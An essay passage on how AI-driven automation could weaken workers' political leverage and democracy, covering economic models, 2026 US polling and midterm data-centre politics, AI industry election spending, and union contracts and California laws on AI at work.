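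*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists several conditions that gave ordinary people leverage. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, and modern states needed many taxpayers and soldiers. The essay concedes that historians and political scientists don't agree on a single theory of what caused democracy.

A simple example shows how AI could weaken workers' leverage. Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods and services a month, all in workplaces that need people. Workers receive $60 billion and owners $40 billion. Workers can afford one three-month general strike a year. During a strike, the owners pay no wages but lose $120 billion of their own income. The workers demand the vote, and the owners expect a government elected by workers to tax away an eighth of their yearly income, or $60 billion.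 Granting the vote would therefore cost the owners less than a strike.

Now suppose AI takes over three-quarters of production. Only $25 billion a month still depends on workers, who get $15 billion of it.

| | Before AI | AI replaces workers | AI adds to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly output | $100bn | $100bn | $400bn |
| Labour's share | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Owners' monthly income | $40bn | $85bn | $340bn |
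| Owners' loss from a three-month strike | $120bn | $30bn | $120bn |
| Yearly cost of the tax to owners | $60bn | $127.5bn | $510bn |

When AI replaces workers, a strike costs the owners a quarter of what it used to, and they would rather endure it than pay the tax. In the last column, workers produce as much as before and AI adds three times that amount. A strike does as much damage as before, but the owners still refuse the tax because it would now apply to a much larger income. They would, however, gladly pay a fixed $60 billion to avoid the strike. Owners who become very rich can therefore easily afford to pay workers not to strike, but have less reason to give them a permanent say over taxes.

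Labour's share of output is only a rough guide to this kind of power. A few hundred technicians who could shut down the country's data centres would have enormous leverage while earning almost none of the country's income. But they might use that leverage to benefit themselves rather than everyone else.

### Revolt, repression and slow decline

A fall in labour's share can also make revolt more likely, because poorly paid workers have less to lose and the owners have more to seize. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, built a formal model of this. Each worker has an imperfect idea of how strong the regime is and decides whether to join a revolt, which succeeds only if enough others join. If the government does nothing, the probability that the regime survives is

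$$P(\text{survives})=\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{s_L}{s_K}$$

Here $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the shares of income that go to labour and capital, and $\beta$ measures how attractive a successful revolt is to workers. If $\beta$ is 3, the regime has a 50% chance of surviving when labour's share is 60%, and about a 6% chance when labour's share is 15%.

In the model, the government acts only for the owners of capital, but it still has a reason to regulate AI. Each company ignores how its automation adds to the risk of revolt, so together they automate more than owners as a group would want. The government can limit automation, share the income or repress the workers. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation spreads, and the tax rate approaches one-half as machines take over nearly every task. Repression costs a fixed share of output, so in the long run the government chooses it unless it is very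 expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak.

The same reasoning applies to a country that starts as a democracy. Suppose repression would cost 20% of output and fail 5% of the time. Once nearly all income goes to capital, owners who stage a coup can expect to keep 76% of it (0.95 × 0.80), so they would prefer a coup to any democracy that could tax them at more than 24%.

This is a warning about incentives rather than a forecast. The model assumes that owners can organise a coup together, and it leaves out lobbying and campaign money, which might get owners what they want without a coup. The paper also notes that the subject lacks systematic evidence. In the historical cases it cites, Mexico's government repressed miners who feared displacement, while US authorities found new ways to compensate coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943.

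Democracy could also weaken without a coup. Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) describes how inequality and weak democracy reinforce each other. Their summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), explains that high inequality increases elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent, and that a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. If every extra point of inequality weakened policy enough to add another half point, an initial one-point rise would eventually grow to two points, and if it added a full point each time, inequality would keep rising.

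Bell and Korinek propose economic measures similar to those for pro-worker AI, along with public funding of campaigns and limits on the "revolving door" between government and industry. These political reforms address the worry that citizens will lose their influence, though they don't regulate AI.

### AI as a kind of oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. It argues that governments and companies spend money on people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools because educated workers earn more, while a government funded by oil needs only enough people to get the oil to port. Economists call the poor growth and high poverty of many resource-rich countries the resource curse.

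*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that if AI could replace human labour, every government and large company would earn its money from AI and gain nothing by investing in people. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a financial reason to pay for the schools. This could be worse than dependence on oil. AI doesn't run out, so a government would have less need to develop other industries, and AI could eventually replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs. Some researchers treat a gradual loss of human influence like this as an existential risk.

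Outcomes vary among oil states. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person (a little over $8,000) and were each ruled by one man for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from AI-rich autocrats, who could detect opposition through surveillance, defeat it with drones and take back any concessions.

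Drago and Laine's argument depends on AI replacing nearly all work, and governments are still far from relying on AI for their revenue. Corporate taxes of every kind brought in 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching where that revenue comes from. If governments come to depend on AI companies as oil states depend on oil, they argue, the curse is taking hold.

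### Votes, courts and Norway

One objection is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies, although most of them don't work. Losing economic leverage might even make voters more determined to restrict AI. Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model automation as a political choice. In their model, when wealth is more concentrated than labour, a system of one person, one vote allows less automation than the market would. A system of one dollar, one vote may allow too much, and both effects grow as wealth becomes more concentrated.

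The disagreement is therefore largely about whether wealth can buy political power, and the evidence is mixed. *Enemy of the democratic state* notes that some studies have linked higher income inequality with less democracy, while others found the opposite. Courts and constitutions can protect citizens who have little economic power if officials, police and soldiers enforce them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove one protection that people have whether or not they earn wages.

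Norway is the best-known counterexample to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and it is still a democracy. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage, an encouraging result for today's democracies. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so Norway isn't a test of what happens when a government hardly needs its workers. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also thinks growth and capable democratic governments may offset some of the harm.

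AI might also spread ability rather than concentrate it. In their work on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it could extend people's judgment and help them learn skills faster. A villager with an AI lawyer could challenge a company she could never have afforded to sue. But if only two companies rent out AI lawyers, the one she uses can raise the price or cut her off. Access is also uneven so far. In the Ipsos survey, about three in ten US workers used AI at work at least weekly, and NationofChange reports that use was concentrated among graduates and people with six-figure incomes. Wider access would give people more economic power, but not necessarily control over the companies that supply AI.

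### When regulation concentrates power

Rules meant to restrain large companies can protect them from competitors. If every developer had to pay $10 million for a safety audit, the bill would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but half of revenue for one with $20 million. Large companies may also help write the rules. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. R Street favours free markets and tends to be sceptical of regulation, but Economic Policy's study raises the same concern about regulatory capture and still recommends more rules. It proposes holding AI companies to the same liability and service standards as makers of other software and people who provide similar services.

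This objection is strongest against rules that cost every developer the same amount. A law that applied only above a certain level of revenue or computing power would burden small companies less. Antitrust law works against the largest companies directly, as long as they can't persuade the government not to enforce it.

Regulation can also concentrate power in the state. A government that licenses AI developers could refuse licences to companies that displease it, or keep the most capable systems for its police and army. *Automation and Repression* notes that AI surveillance may make repression cheaper, which would strengthen the model's conclusion.

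The popular idea of putting half of AI companies' stock into a public fund carries a similar risk. It would spread the money more widely, but the government would earn more from AI and depend less on taxing its citizens, which is how Drago and Laine think the curse begins. The fund could also give officials a financial reason to go easy on the companies. Paying dividends directly to every citizen would reduce the first problem, because the government wouldn't get the money. The plan would still depend heavily on whether courts and voters could stop a later government from taking over the fund.

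### What the public believes

Few people seem to accept the full argument about democracy, which is that citizens would lose political influence if the economy no longer needed their work. None of these polls included a question about this. The closest question, on civil unrest, measures something different, since people who expect unrest presumably think workers will still be able to cause trouble.

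A simpler sense of unfairness fits the answers better. In polling by Blue Rose Research (2026), 64% said things in America were "rigged for the elite" and more than half thought big corporations were raising prices unfairly, according to Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*. Neither statement mentions AI, but people who already believe the economy favours the rich would expect AI's profits to go to the rich as well, without needing a theory about strikes or oil states.

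They could still be right about who will gain. MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive* describes Acemoglu's view that US deindustrialisation and rising inequality since about 1980 have alienated many workers from public institutions. If he is right, a general sense of unfairness may partly reflect the decline in workers' economic position that the theory describes, even if few people would put it that way.

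It is less clear that this feeling makes people want AI itself regulated. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 66% of the UK public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and 53% wanted a tax on companies that replace workers, to pay for retraining. The 66% is close to the 65% who expected investors and large companies to gain most, but the summary doesn't report whether they were the same people. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, trust in technology firms didn't predict support for regulation. Resentment of rich companies may therefore explain why people want a share of AI's profits better than why they want safety tests or licences.

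## How public concern reaches parties and elections

Politicians can ignore a majority if few people in it would change their vote over the issue. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 700 want AI regulated and 100 are against it, but only 2% of the supporters would switch parties over it, compared with 20% of the opponents. A candidate who backs regulation gains 14 votes and loses 20. Campaign money can add to the opponents' advantage, because a company has more reason to fight a costly rule than any one voter has to fight for it.

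A poll in which two-thirds of people support regulation is weak evidence of what legislators will do. Legislators' decisions depend more on how highly voters rank the issue and whether those voters trust any party to act on it.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Few Americans named AI as their top issue at any point in 2026. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, cites two polls from early in the year. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll commissioned by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had lost a primary for Congress in June. The later results come from two reviews of the November midterm elections for Congress, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

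| Date in 2026 | Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Blue Rose Research | Importance of AI compared with other issues | Outside the top 20, but rising fastest |
| April | Fox News | Most important issue, in people's own words | At most 1% named AI |
| September | Poll for Bores's organisation | Which of 13 issues voters care about | AI came last |
| October | NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
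| October | TrueDot | Most important of 15 issues in their vote | 3% named data centres |
| November | AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% called them crucial |
| November | NBC News exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote | 56% called them crucial or a major factor |

The rise from 1% to 3% is small, and some of it may come from the wording. Fox News let people answer in their own words, while TrueDot gave them a list that included data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, as a reminder. By autumn, pollsters were also asking mainly about data centres, and people who chose them may have been thinking of electricity bills.

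The jump from 3% to 56% comes mostly from the different questions asked, since voters can name only one top issue but can call many issues major factors. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI and data centres came well behind all of these.

TrueDot tested how much the wording matters. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the poll and would presumably prefer the lower figure, but the voters were split at random, so the 24-point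 gap is still good evidence that the wording matters.

These polls may still understate how much AI matters to voters who fear for their jobs. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy the country's most important issue. A bookkeeper who expects software to replace her could have given that answer. No pollster in the table asked people whether they had voted on the issue of AI and jobs.

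### Voters who trust neither party

Voters who care about AI also need a party they trust to handle it. Labow reports that in September 2026, 39% of US adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. President Trump also rated poorly, with 31% approving of how he dealt with AI and 67% disapproving, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

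Neither party had a secure lead on the issue. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge on AI (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). After the election, a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground races (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power had an interest in that result, and its question covered only data centres. Voters may well trust Democrats to block data centres without trusting them to regulate AI.

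Many voters also doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, whichever party runs it. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in its ability to do so, according to Fox News (2026). That share had barely changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. The most confident groups in 2026 were strong supporters of Trump (57%) and Republican men (55%), so people probably trust the government more when their own side is in charge. A voter who wants AI regulated can still oppose a particular bill because she expects officials to enforce it badly.

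Distrust gives parties less reason to act, because they can't expect much credit for doing so. But a party that won over even a quarter of the 39% would gain a clear lead on the issue.

### How fear of job loss can discourage political action

Fear of displacement may make people less willing to take part in politics. The main evidence is *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026), which begins with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. This belief was particularly common in richer countries, according to LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026).

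In a survey, people who saw AI as replacing labour were less satisfied with how democracy worked in their country and less engaged in the politics of technology, such as debates over how society should use it. Both links remained after controlling for attitudes to technology, political views and social background. But they don't establish that views of AI caused the dissatisfaction or disengagement, because someone who has given up on politics may also expect the worst from AI.

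Researchers ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, then replicated it with a nationally representative sample of 1,200 in the United States. They preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis happened to work. They showed each participant a future in which AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. In both countries, people who saw the future in which AI replaced labour reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI.

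ScienceBlog describes the effect on trust as "very large". By a common convention, that means a gap of at least 1.2 standard deviations, so the average person in the job-replacing group would have lost more trust than about 88% of the other group. Few messages in political experiments have effects close to that size.

The researchers compared a bleak future with a hopeful one, so the promise of new jobs may explain part of the gap by reassuring some people. The effect may also fade, since participants answered straight after imagining the scenario, and the effects of the speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested had faded within about two months. A fluke is unlikely, though, because Granulo and colleagues' preprint had reported the same pattern in a smaller US experiment with 400 people.

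If warnings about job losses make supporters of AI regulation less likely to act, they could weaken pressure on legislators even as support grows. Suppose 650 people in a town of 1,000 want AI regulated, and one in ten of them, or 65 people, writes to a legislator or joins a campaign. If the warnings raise support to 700 but cut activity to one in twelve, only about 58 people are active. A poll would show growing demand while legislators heard from fewer people. Battiston and colleagues found a similar pattern in which a pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention but not willingness to sign a petition.

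But people who lose trust in democracy don't necessarily withdraw from politics. Voters exposed to industrial robots turned to radical-right parties. The experiments measured willingness to engage with AI policy, not to vote. The effect may also depend on whether people think they can change anything. Granulo suggests telling the public that democratic choices can still shape AI's future. Doing so might change what people believe about AI's effect on jobs. Politicians who want support for regulation might therefore do better to offer voters a specific choice than to warn them about layoffs.

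### AI hiring and the 2024 election

One of the first studies of how AI has affected real elections is about people who gained from the technology. Antoniades and colleagues used millions of job advertisements to estimate the share of each county's demand for workers that came from AI jobs. Each standard-deviation increase in that share was linked to a Democratic gain in 2024 of about 5 percentage points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

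That effect is large for so few jobs. One standard deviation is an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in AI's share of vacancies, or ten extra advertisements in a county with 10,000. Ten more programmers are too few to shift a county's vote on their own, so AI hiring may partly reflect other improvements in the local economy. The researchers controlled for robots, import competition, the Covid-19 pandemic and broad local economic change, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

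Kamala Harris lost the election, so "helped Democrats" means they did better in these counties than they otherwise would have.

The measure also misses displacement, because it counts only the engineers in a city that gains machine-learning engineers and loses call centre workers. The results also don't suggest that AI will keep helping Democrats. If moderates were rewarding the president's party for a stronger local economy, Republicans should have benefited since January 2025, though the arrival of educated workers would still favour Democrats. Antoniades and colleagues studied only presidential elections because moderates are less likely to vote in other elections, so their results are a poor guide to the midterms.

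### What candidates said in 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. AI came up in several prominent races, but mostly through data centres.

In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. Lundry reports that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had described data centres in an August memo as an anchor around Husted's neck. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data centre approvals. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat against Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". A billboard for a Democratic candidate in Minnesota carried the words "lower prices, not data centers".

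Republicans were in a harder position. Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, and Reason describes him as perhaps the only national politician who still spoke well of data centres. Many Republican candidates had little to gain from agreeing with him, because most of their party's voters didn't want a data centre nearby either.

Jobs got less attention in these campaigns. One reason may be that a data centre needs permission from local or state officials, so a candidate can promise to refuse it. A company doesn't need government permission to stop hiring junior accountants, so a candidate who wanted to prevent that would have to propose a new kind of law and defend its cost.

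The parties did differ on jobs in state legislatures. Hall used AI coding agents to compile the AI bills that state legislators proposed or passed over three years. Democrats' bills were mostly about employers who monitor workers or let software make decisions such as hiring and firing. Republicans' bills tended to be about collecting data on AI's effect on jobs and coordinating training. Hall calls these bills modest, and in May he found none that dealt with the mass displacement that AI companies' own leaders were predicting. Even Bores, the candidate best known for his AI policies, proposed less than OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested in their policy papers.

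### Money for and against regulation

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks supported candidates from both parties, so the spending was partly a fight between AI companies over how strict the rules should be.

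The biggest fight was over Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in a Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending therefore didn't stop a supporter of AI safety from winning the nomination, though it may have discouraged politicians elsewhere from writing similar laws.

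The networks then grew more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left of the roughly $100 million it started with.

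The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost. Republicans did badly everywhere, and those Public First supported fared no better, so Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

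*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the cryptocurrency industry's spending as well as the AI industry's. The side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. AI groups accounted for roughly a third of the spending, so the figure is better evidence about crypto than about AI.

Campaign money did not make AI popular, but it may have had less visible effects. A legislator in a safe seat who received help from Leading the Future still votes on AI bills, perhaps while few constituents are paying attention.

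### Local votes against data centres

Lundry tracked 47 local measures on data centres in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, counted 40 wins out of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn four decisions to rezone land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

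The margins were largest when the question was concrete. The restrictive side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, but 51% in votes on procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. Its one defeat was on a rule of this kind in Harwood, North Dakota, that would have required an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters found a similar pattern. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

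If opponents had mainly objected to AI, they should have opposed data centres in another state almost as strongly, since the software works the same wherever the computers are. Other survey answers also point to local costs. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their biggest worry about data centres, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life.

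Fear of job loss could account for some of the 15% who named harms from AI, but hardly for a 73% majority. The votes also came from places where residents faced or feared a data centre proposal, so they aren't a representative sample of the country.

Even so, opponents of AI can use these votes. A town that refuses a data centre over electricity bills still makes AI slightly more expensive to run, and enough refusals would slow the industry down whatever the voters' motives. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. These people turned out when local ballots gave them a decision to make, although their low trust in politicians might have kept them at home.

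### How much AI mattered to the result

Data centres were unpopular in national exit polls. In the CBS News poll, 76% of voters opposed one in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. Most opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concludes that the issue helped Democratic candidates. In the Ohio Senate race, voters who opposed local data centres chose Brown (CBS News, 2026).

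Opponents of data centres would have leaned Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed any votes, because Democrats were more likely to oppose them. In an electorate with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, there would be 87 Democratic opponents for every 62 Republican ones. Most Republicans who opposed data centres voted for Republicans anyway, so they evidently cared more about something else.

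Other evidence suggests a modest effect. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been quicker to try a new message. A better test would compare the swing to Democrats in towns facing a proposed data centre with the swing in similar towns with no such proposal.

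The economy explains more of the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) reported that voters who thought the economy was in bad shape, or whose own finances had worsened, backed Democrats for the House. Lundry calls data centres the part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. On that reading, AI helped the Democrats mainly by raising fears about electricity bills, and the new majority has no clear mandate on AI and jobs.

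### Will the backlash wait for unemployment?

Hall argues the real backlash against AI hasn't begun. By backlash he means concrete demands for punitive policies, rather than negative opinions in polls. He predicts it will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. A two-point rise from November's rate of 4.0% would put about 3.4 million more people out of work, about 16 times the number of layoffs companies have attributed to AI.

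Hall gets the figure from research on presidential elections, which finds that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary and that the research covers ordinary downturns, in which output falls along with employment. If AI eliminated jobs while the economy boomed, he thinks voters could be angrier, because they would see others getting rich.

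The midterms are a partial test of this view. In May, Hall cited an argument that people opposed data centres mainly because they didn't want them nearby. Six months later, although unemployment was low, dozens of towns had voted for concrete, punitive measures such as bans and pauses. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. So some kind of backlash arrived early. But the evidence on electricity bills supports the argument Hall cited, and candidates said little about job losses, so his prediction of a backlash over jobs still stands.

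Using unemployment as the trigger is easier to criticise. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it barely reflects graduates who take café jobs because no law firm is hiring. Hall himself notes that economists expect unemployment of only 6% even if AI advances very rapidly, but a larger fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. AI could therefore eliminate millions of jobs and only just push unemployment to his threshold.

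Hall also cites research showing that people judge the economy by what happens to others like them. If AI hit young graduates first, their parents and friends might turn against the technology long before the national unemployment rate moved by two points.

Even a large rise in unemployment might produce only a change of government. Hall's figure comes from research on how many votes the president's party loses, which doesn't show what voters want instead. Workers exposed to robots voted against mainstream parties but didn't get any limits on robots.

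France shows that high unemployment alone isn't enough. Unemployment there was above 9% in 2017, when Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president, proposed a tax on robots and a basic income because he expected automation to leave less work for people. He won 6.4% of the vote in the first round. Many Socialists had already left for Emmanuel Macron or Jean-Luc Mélenchon, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the robot tax. But French voters had heard for years that unemployment came from the financial crisis or rigid labour laws, and one campaign didn't persuade them to blame automation. Hall's second condition, a public that holds AI responsible, may be harder to meet than the first.

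## What unions have won and what companies offer instead

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, but a union can win rules on AI without a national majority. It can strike in one industry, or withhold its support from a governor who hopes to become president. The union has to turn a general worry about AI into a precise demand, because a contract or a bill must set out what employers may do.

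### Contracts in Hollywood

In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118, partly because they feared studios would use generative AI to replace them or pay them less. The contracts they won let studios use AI on certain conditions.

| Union | What the contract required | What it stopped studios from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | AI can't count as a writer, and its output can't count as source material | Paying a writer only for a rewrite of an AI draft, or reducing her credit |
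| Writers | Studios must say when they hand a writer AI-generated material, and can't make writers use AI | Passing off AI text as human work |
| Actors | Studios need an actor's consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, for a digital replica | Scanning an actor once and using the scan in anything |
| Actors | When a replica made with the actor's help stands in for them, studios pay for the days the actor would have worked | Saving on wages by using the replica |
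| Actors | Studios must notify the union, and bargain over payment, if an artificial performer takes a human's place | Replacing actors without the union knowing |

Several of these clauses work by removing the savings a company would get from using AI. Suppose a studio pays a writer $100,000 for a new script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without such a clause, it could have a program write the first draft and pay her $40,000 to fix it. The contract would require the studio to pay her the full $100,000, so the AI draft would save nothing on her fee.

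The contracts didn't guarantee anyone a job. A studio could still make fewer programmes, and the clause on artificial performers only required it to negotiate. The writers' union didn't win a ban on using its members' scripts to train AI, but it kept the right to argue that such training was illegal.

Video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 and ratified a contract a year later. The contract lets them suspend their consent to new uses of their digital replicas during a strike, so a company can't replace strikers with copies of themselves. In May 2025 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a complaint against a subsidiary of Epic Games that had used AI to voice Darth Vader in *Fortnite*. The family of the late James Earl Jones had agreed to the use of his voice, but the union objected that the company hadn't bargained over replacing other actors' work.

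### Contracts on the docks

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, wanted tighter limits on automation. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The two sides did not settle the automation dispute until January 2025, after President-elect Donald Trump had publicly backed the union.

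The contract, which runs until September 2030, kept an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but they must agree staffing levels and worker protections with the union. They also promised to add jobs when they install certain new cranes.

Dockworkers could win this contract because a strike at the ports holds up goods for half the country. Junior accountants have no such power, and only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union. The contract also raises costs for importers and their customers whenever a machine could have done the work more cheaply.

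Not all unions try to keep machines out. West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanise in return for guaranteed earnings and money for early retirement. That deal was closer to a compensatory policy. Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their work.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bill

Laws can cover the nine in ten workers without a union. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced California's best-known attempt, SB 7, in March 2025. According to Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill* (2025), it would have required human oversight when software made decisions such as hiring, firing and discipline. Employers would also have had to notify workers and let them see the data.

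Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill's "sweeping approach" and offered to work on something more targeted (CalChamber, 2025).

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) summarizes the arguments for and against the June version. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those managers, or 12% of all those surveyed, let AI make such decisions without human input. McNerney gave the example of a software developer whose employer's system dismissed him by mistake and locked him out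 of the building. He lost three weeks' pay before the company corrected the error. Business groups replied that the bill would expose even the smallest employers to compliance costs and lawsuits, and would discourage the use of tools that could reduce bias.

The June version required a human reviewer to carry out an independent investigation, and it allowed workers and their unions to sue. Legislators then narrowed it. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the final text works as follows:

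- An employer can't discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the output of an automated system.
- If it relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files. If the person can't, the employer may not act on it.
- The employer must tell the worker that it used the system, and describe the worker's data on request.
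- The state labour commissioner can order remedies such as reinstatement, and each violation can bring a $500 penalty.
- A union contract can waive the law if it protects workers from automated management in some other way.

Sources disagree on whether workers can still sue. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) says they can't, while California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) says they can. McNerney wrote the bill and is more likely to be right. If he is, the law depends heavily on how many cases public officials take up, because $500 is only about two days' pay for someone earning $60,000.

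The Assembly passed the bill by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

SB 947 addresses the fear that a machine will judge someone unfairly and nobody will check. It does little about job displacement, because a company can still replace 200 clerks with software as long as a person makes the decision.

### Which workers got protection from replacement

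Other California bills did protect jobs directly. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one law that prevents the state university system from replacing its teaching staff with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. A third makes businesses provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

Two of these three laws cover public education, where the state employs the workers or provides the funding. A public school can't move to another state, and it has no competitor that will undercut it with AI teachers. The third law helps call centre workers by giving customers a right that many customers want anyway. Legislators passed no general limit on replacing workers in private companies.

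The unions had pushed for nine AI bills and told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected healthcare workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The unions' federation represents 2.3 million members, so a Democrat with national ambitions has a strong reason to listen to it even if few voters rank AI first. But the bills had also become weaker since 2025, and Newsom might have signed them without that pressure. One bill he signed had started as a broad restriction on workplace surveillance and ended as a ban on surveillance in bathrooms. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, welcomed the package but noted that the country has few other laws like it.

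### Making employers report AI layoffs

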